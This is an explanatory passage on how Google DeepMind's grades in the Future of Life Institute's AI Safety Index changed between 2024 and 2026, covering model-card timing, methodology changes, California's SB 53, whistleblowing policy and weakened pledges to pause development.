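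Google has revised the report since June, so some of these details may be later additions, but the original did cover the frontier safety tests. *Gemini 2.5 Pro From 0506 to 0605*, a review written after its release, described a 70-page report with a section on safety, but said its key information was already known. Publishing the report earlier might therefore have gained Google DeepMind some credit in Risk Assessment, but probably not much.

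A little credit would not have changed the overall grade. Google DeepMind was 1.43 points short of a C across the six domains, and matching Anthropic's scores in both Risk Assessment and Information Sharing would have added only 1.40. The delay alone could have cost Google DeepMind a C only if reviewers had deducted more than that for it.

Google published the fuller card before the evidence deadline, and a longer delay could have lowered its grade. Meta said it had tested its model for severe risks but published almost no details, much like Google in its April card, and scored 1.0 in Risk Assessment. With Meta's score instead of its own 1.80, Google DeepMind would have averaged 1.63 overall, a D+ instead of a C-.

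### Later models and legal deadlines

Google was quicker to publish a model card for its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the card to 18 November 2025, the day Google launched the model.

In addition to companies' voluntary promises, a California law now governs when safety documentation must be published. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

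SB 53 also addresses the argument over "experimental" releases. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, unless its main purpose in doing so is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could try to rely on that exception for an early version released to gather feedback, but it would have a hard time with a model open to every user of a popular app.

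Google has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets a firmer deadline for reporting to regulators than for informing the public. Companies agree to give the European Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time they put one of the most capable models on the EU market, with a short extension in some cases. They have to publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

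## How did Google respond, and how has its grade changed since 2024?

Google DeepMind's grade rose from a D+ in December 2024 to a C- in July 2025 and a C in December 2025, and was still a C in July 2026. The institute changed its indicators, grading standards and panel over that period, so the grades track improvement only roughly. In July 2025 a company spokesperson replied that the Index did not cover all of Google DeepMind's safety work. The company has since answered both of the institute's surveys and followed part of its advice. Reviewers still object to the company's lobbying and, since 2026, to its weaker commitment to pause development.

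### The D+ of December 2024

Google DeepMind came second of six companies in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, with a D+ (1.55). Anthropic led with a C (2.13), and OpenAI came third with a D+ (1.32).

Google DeepMind did best in Current Harms. Gemini 1.5 Pro, its flagship model at the time, resisted jailbreaks better than the other models tested, and reviewers called the SynthID watermark a leading practice. They also commended the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. It had run four trials of AI persuasion with 100 people each, including one on whether a model could talk people into giving money to charity. It had also asked professional forecasters when dangerous capabilities were likely to appear.

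Google DeepMind scored worst in Safety Frameworks. It had published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework earlier that year, and reviewers found that it lacked the detail outsiders needed to judge whether it would work. They also objected to lobbying against SB 1047 and the EU AI Act, and thought that being part of Alphabet limited the company's freedom to put safety first.

| Domain | December 2024 | July 2025 | Change |
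|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 2.10 | 1.80 | -0.30 |
| Current Harms | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.80 | 1.50 | +0.70 |
| Existential Safety | 1.10 | 0.77 | -0.33 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.68 | 1.00 | -0.68 |
| Information Sharing (in 2024, Transparency and Communication) | 1.13 | 3.00 | +1.87 |
| **Total** | **9.31** | **10.57** | **+1.26** |
| **Total divided by 6** | **1.55** | **1.76** | **+0.21** |

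### How comparable the D+ and the C- are

Google DeepMind gained points in only two domains between the editions, and most of the gain came from Information Sharing. The average of the five domains other than Information Sharing fell from 1.64 to 1.51.

The institute had largely rebuilt the Information Sharing domain. In 2024 it had five indicators, including lobbying on safety laws. For July 2025 the institute moved lobbying to Governance and Accountability and added indicators that Google DeepMind could get credit for, such as reporting to the G7's Hiroshima process. Moving lobbying would tend to raise the company's Information Sharing score and lower its Governance and Accountability score, and the scores did move in those directions. But the two domains together still gained 1.19 points, nearly all of the rise in the total.

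A penalty may also have lowered the 2024 score. The institute cut the transparency grade by one step for any company that chose not to engage with its survey, and Google DeepMind had sent links instead of answers. In July 2025, the survey was only one of six indicators in that domain.

The institute cut the Index's indicators from 42 to 33, dropping those on carbon offsets, military uses and boards of directors, among others. In Safety Frameworks, it replaced eight indicators with SaferAI's four headings. Google DeepMind's gain in that domain probably reflects some real improvement, because the company had since moved to version 2.0 of its framework. But OpenAI gained 1.10 points there, more than Google DeepMind did.

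The institute also rewrote its grading standards. In 2024, a C in Risk Assessment meant a serious effort with notable limitations. In July 2025, it meant moderate confidence that a company's tests would catch dangerous capabilities in time. A company can make a serious effort and still inspire little confidence, so the fall from 2.10 to 1.80 may reflect a stricter standard rather than worse testing.

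The review panel also changed. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, left because he lacked time, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replaced him. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University and a former visiting researcher at Google, did not take part in the July 2025 edition. At least four reviewers graded each domain in 2024, but apparently two graded most domains in July 2025, so each reviewer's opinion probably counted for more. Adding DeepSeek should not have affected Google DeepMind's score, because the grading standards are absolute.

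Five of the six companies graded in both editions scored higher in July 2025. This could mean that the marking was more generous or that most of the industry had improved, but in either case Google DeepMind gained the least of the five.

OpenAI gained the most (0.78 points) and went from 0.23 behind Google DeepMind to 0.34 ahead. The largest contribution to this reversal came from Current Harms, where OpenAI rose from 1.68 to 3.00 while Google DeepMind stayed at 2.50. Reviewers had called OpenAI's models particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks in 2024, but in 2025 they noted progress in making them more robust. The institute had also changed some of the tests. Hardin gave better transparency as part of the reason, but the scores show this less clearly, since OpenAI gained 2.12 points in Information Sharing and Google DeepMind gained 1.87.

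### Google's response

For the first edition, the institute sent companies an 85-question survey. Google DeepMind replied by email with links to public material, including its Frontier Safety Framework, papers on testing Gemini, and interviews with Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg. Anthropic and Meta also sent links, xAI and Zhipu AI filled in the survey, and OpenAI declined to share anything.

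The Future of Life Institute sent a much shorter survey for the July 2025 edition. OpenAI took part this time, but Google DeepMind did not respond.

On 17 July, the day the Index was published, the Guardian's *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025) quoted a Google DeepMind spokesperson responding to both the Index and a SaferAI report released that day. The spokesperson said the two reports did not take into account "all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts" and added: "Our comprehensive approach to AI safety and security extends well beyond what's captured."

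This is true. The institute itself describes its 33 indicators as a subset of important practices, and it left the technical report on Gemini 2.5 out of its grading sheet. But in the quoted comments, Google DeepMind named no safety effort that the institute had missed and disputed none of its findings. The company had also just skipped a survey designed to fill such gaps.

Google DeepMind answered the surveys for the December 2025 and July 2026 editions. Answering can raise a company's grades, which gave it an incentive to take part, but Tegmark told Axios that the companies' growing participation "shows that they care." Google does not appear to have commented publicly on either of its C grades. Axios' report on the July 2026 edition included a reply from the French company Mistral but none from Google.

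### The four recommendations

In July 2025 the institute gave four examples of how Google DeepMind could raise its score "with relatively modest effort". It recommended that the company publish its full whistleblowing policy, publish test results for models without safety guardrails, improve coordination between its safety team and Google's policy team, and disclose and invest more in third-party evaluation.

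Google DeepMind has since disclosed much more about whistleblowing but has apparently not published a full policy. The Future of Life Institute (2025) released the company's survey answers, in which it linked to Google's public code of conduct and mentioned "several internal policies that cover whistleblowing". It said the rules protect current and former employees, contractors and research partners, and allow anonymous reports. It also said that it acknowledges reports within 7 days and gives a final outcome within 90, and that whistleblowers can go to regulators if it misses these deadlines. No other company reported having such deadlines.

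The answers also cover two points on which the institute had given Google DeepMind zero in July 2025. The company said its policy covers breaches of its safety framework. It also said its confidentiality agreements restrict only public disclosure and explicitly allow staff to raise concerns internally or with regulators. If this was already true in July, the zeros reflected poor disclosure rather than missing protections. But outsiders still cannot check the answers against the internal policies, and the main reason to publish those policies is to allow such checks. The institute counted the new details as progress in December 2025, and whistleblowing was not among its main recommendations to the company in July 2026.

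It is unclear whether Google DeepMind has published results for models without guardrails, partly because it depends on what counts as a guardrail. In 2024 the institute noted that the company had tested a model "without safety filters", but could not tell whether the model had still been through safety training. Such training might have made the model refuse some tasks that it was able to do.

The institute has not repeated this request in its main recommendations. In December 2025 it asked Google DeepMind to test models in more realistic conditions, including noisy and adversarial ones. By then the company's Risk Assessment grade had risen from a C- to a C+. The higher grade may reflect fuller testing or disclosure, but it does not show that the company had tested a helpful-only model. In July 2026 the institute praised Anthropic for working hard to bring out its models' full abilities,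 but did not list this among Google DeepMind's strengths.

Outsiders cannot see how well the safety team and Google's policy team coordinate, so the best evidence is what the company argues for in public. Judging by that, little had changed. The Future of Life Institute advised Google DeepMind in December 2025 to lobby less against state AI safety laws, and in July 2026 to align its policy positions with its leaders' safety commitments. It gave OpenAI similar advice both times.

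Lobbying is imperfect evidence of poor coordination, because safety researchers and lobbyists could agree that a particular bill was badly drafted. But the institute's 2026 criticism went beyond individual bills. It found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave the public reassurances that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

Google DeepMind has taken some steps on outside testing. In a post on 11 December 2025, it described its partnership with the UK AI Security Institute and called collaboration with independent experts essential to responsible development (Google DeepMind, 2025). By then the Future of Life Institute was more concerned with how independent the outside evaluators were, and wanted Google DeepMind to ensure that they were not "selectively chosen and compensated".

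That advice is in tension with the earlier call to invest more in third-party evaluation, since investment usually means paying evaluators. Payment need not make a test unreliable, and companies routinely pay their financial auditors. It matters more whether evaluators can decide what to test and publish the results without the company's permission. In July 2026 the institute recommended an independent audit, so it evidently considered the company's existing arrangements inadequate.

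### The C grades of December 2025 and July 2026

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall grade** | **C- (1.76)** | **C (2.08)** | **C (2.01)** |
| Rank | 3rd of 7 | 3rd of 8 | 3rd of 9 |
| Answered the survey | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Risk Assessment | C- | C+ | C+ |
| Current Harms | C+ | C | C |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | C+ | C |
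| Existential Safety | D- | D | D |
| Governance and Accountability | D | C- | C- |
| Information Sharing | B | C | B- |

Google DeepMind scored 2.08 in December 2025, its highest score so far. It improved in four domains, most of all in Safety Frameworks. The Future of Life Institute highlighted the completed survey and the details about whistleblowing as signs of progress. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November, so the grade does not cover Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released ten days later.

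Google DeepMind's grade for Information Sharing fell from a B to a C even though the company had answered the survey. The institute had changed the domain again, expanding it from six indicators to ten and moving lobbying back into it. These changes probably lowered that grade and helped raise the company's grade for Governance and Accountability. The institute had organised the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, a call for a ban, and one of the new indicators was whether a company had endorsed it, which measures agreement with the institute more than openness.

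The December 2025 edition also contained new criticisms. The institute asked Google DeepMind to do more to prevent psychological harm to users and to consider distancing itself from Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. It also wanted the company's critical capability levels for cyberattacks to reflect how many attacks a model could make possible.

In July 2026 Google DeepMind narrowly kept its C, scoring 2.01 when a C requires an average of 2.00. If three reviewers graded a domain, a grade one step lower from one of them would have reduced the overall grade to a C-. OpenAI also received a C, but its score of 2.28 was close to a C+.

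The institute had added two indicators to Current Harms. One covered companies' responses to serious incidents, and the other covered military use of their models, which the institute had included in 2024 and dropped in 2025. Reviewers now described the industry's move into military work as an emerging risk, and the institute named Google DeepMind among the companies that had gradually reversed earlier bans. The company's Current Harms grade stayed at C.

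The institute again praised Google DeepMind's watermarking. It also credited the company with extending the Frontier Safety Framework to manipulation, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and the internal use of models. Yet the grade for Safety Frameworks fell from a C+ to a C. The institute wanted more measurable thresholds and a senior executive responsible for risk. It could not tell which internal body, if any, could halt a model's deployment independently of the company's executives.

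Weakened promises to pause may also have contributed to the lower grade. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. Reviewers thought these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding".

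Google DeepMind's commitment was already weak. SaferAI had scored it at 10% in 2025, and the panel had found that no company properly defined when it would pause.

Hassabis has said he would support a pause, and Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of one. The institute points out that all these statements depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that each can verify. There is a reasonable case for that condition, since a company that stops alone may lose the lead to a less careful competitor without making the public any safer. But if every company waits for the others, none will stop. None of the statements defines what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.
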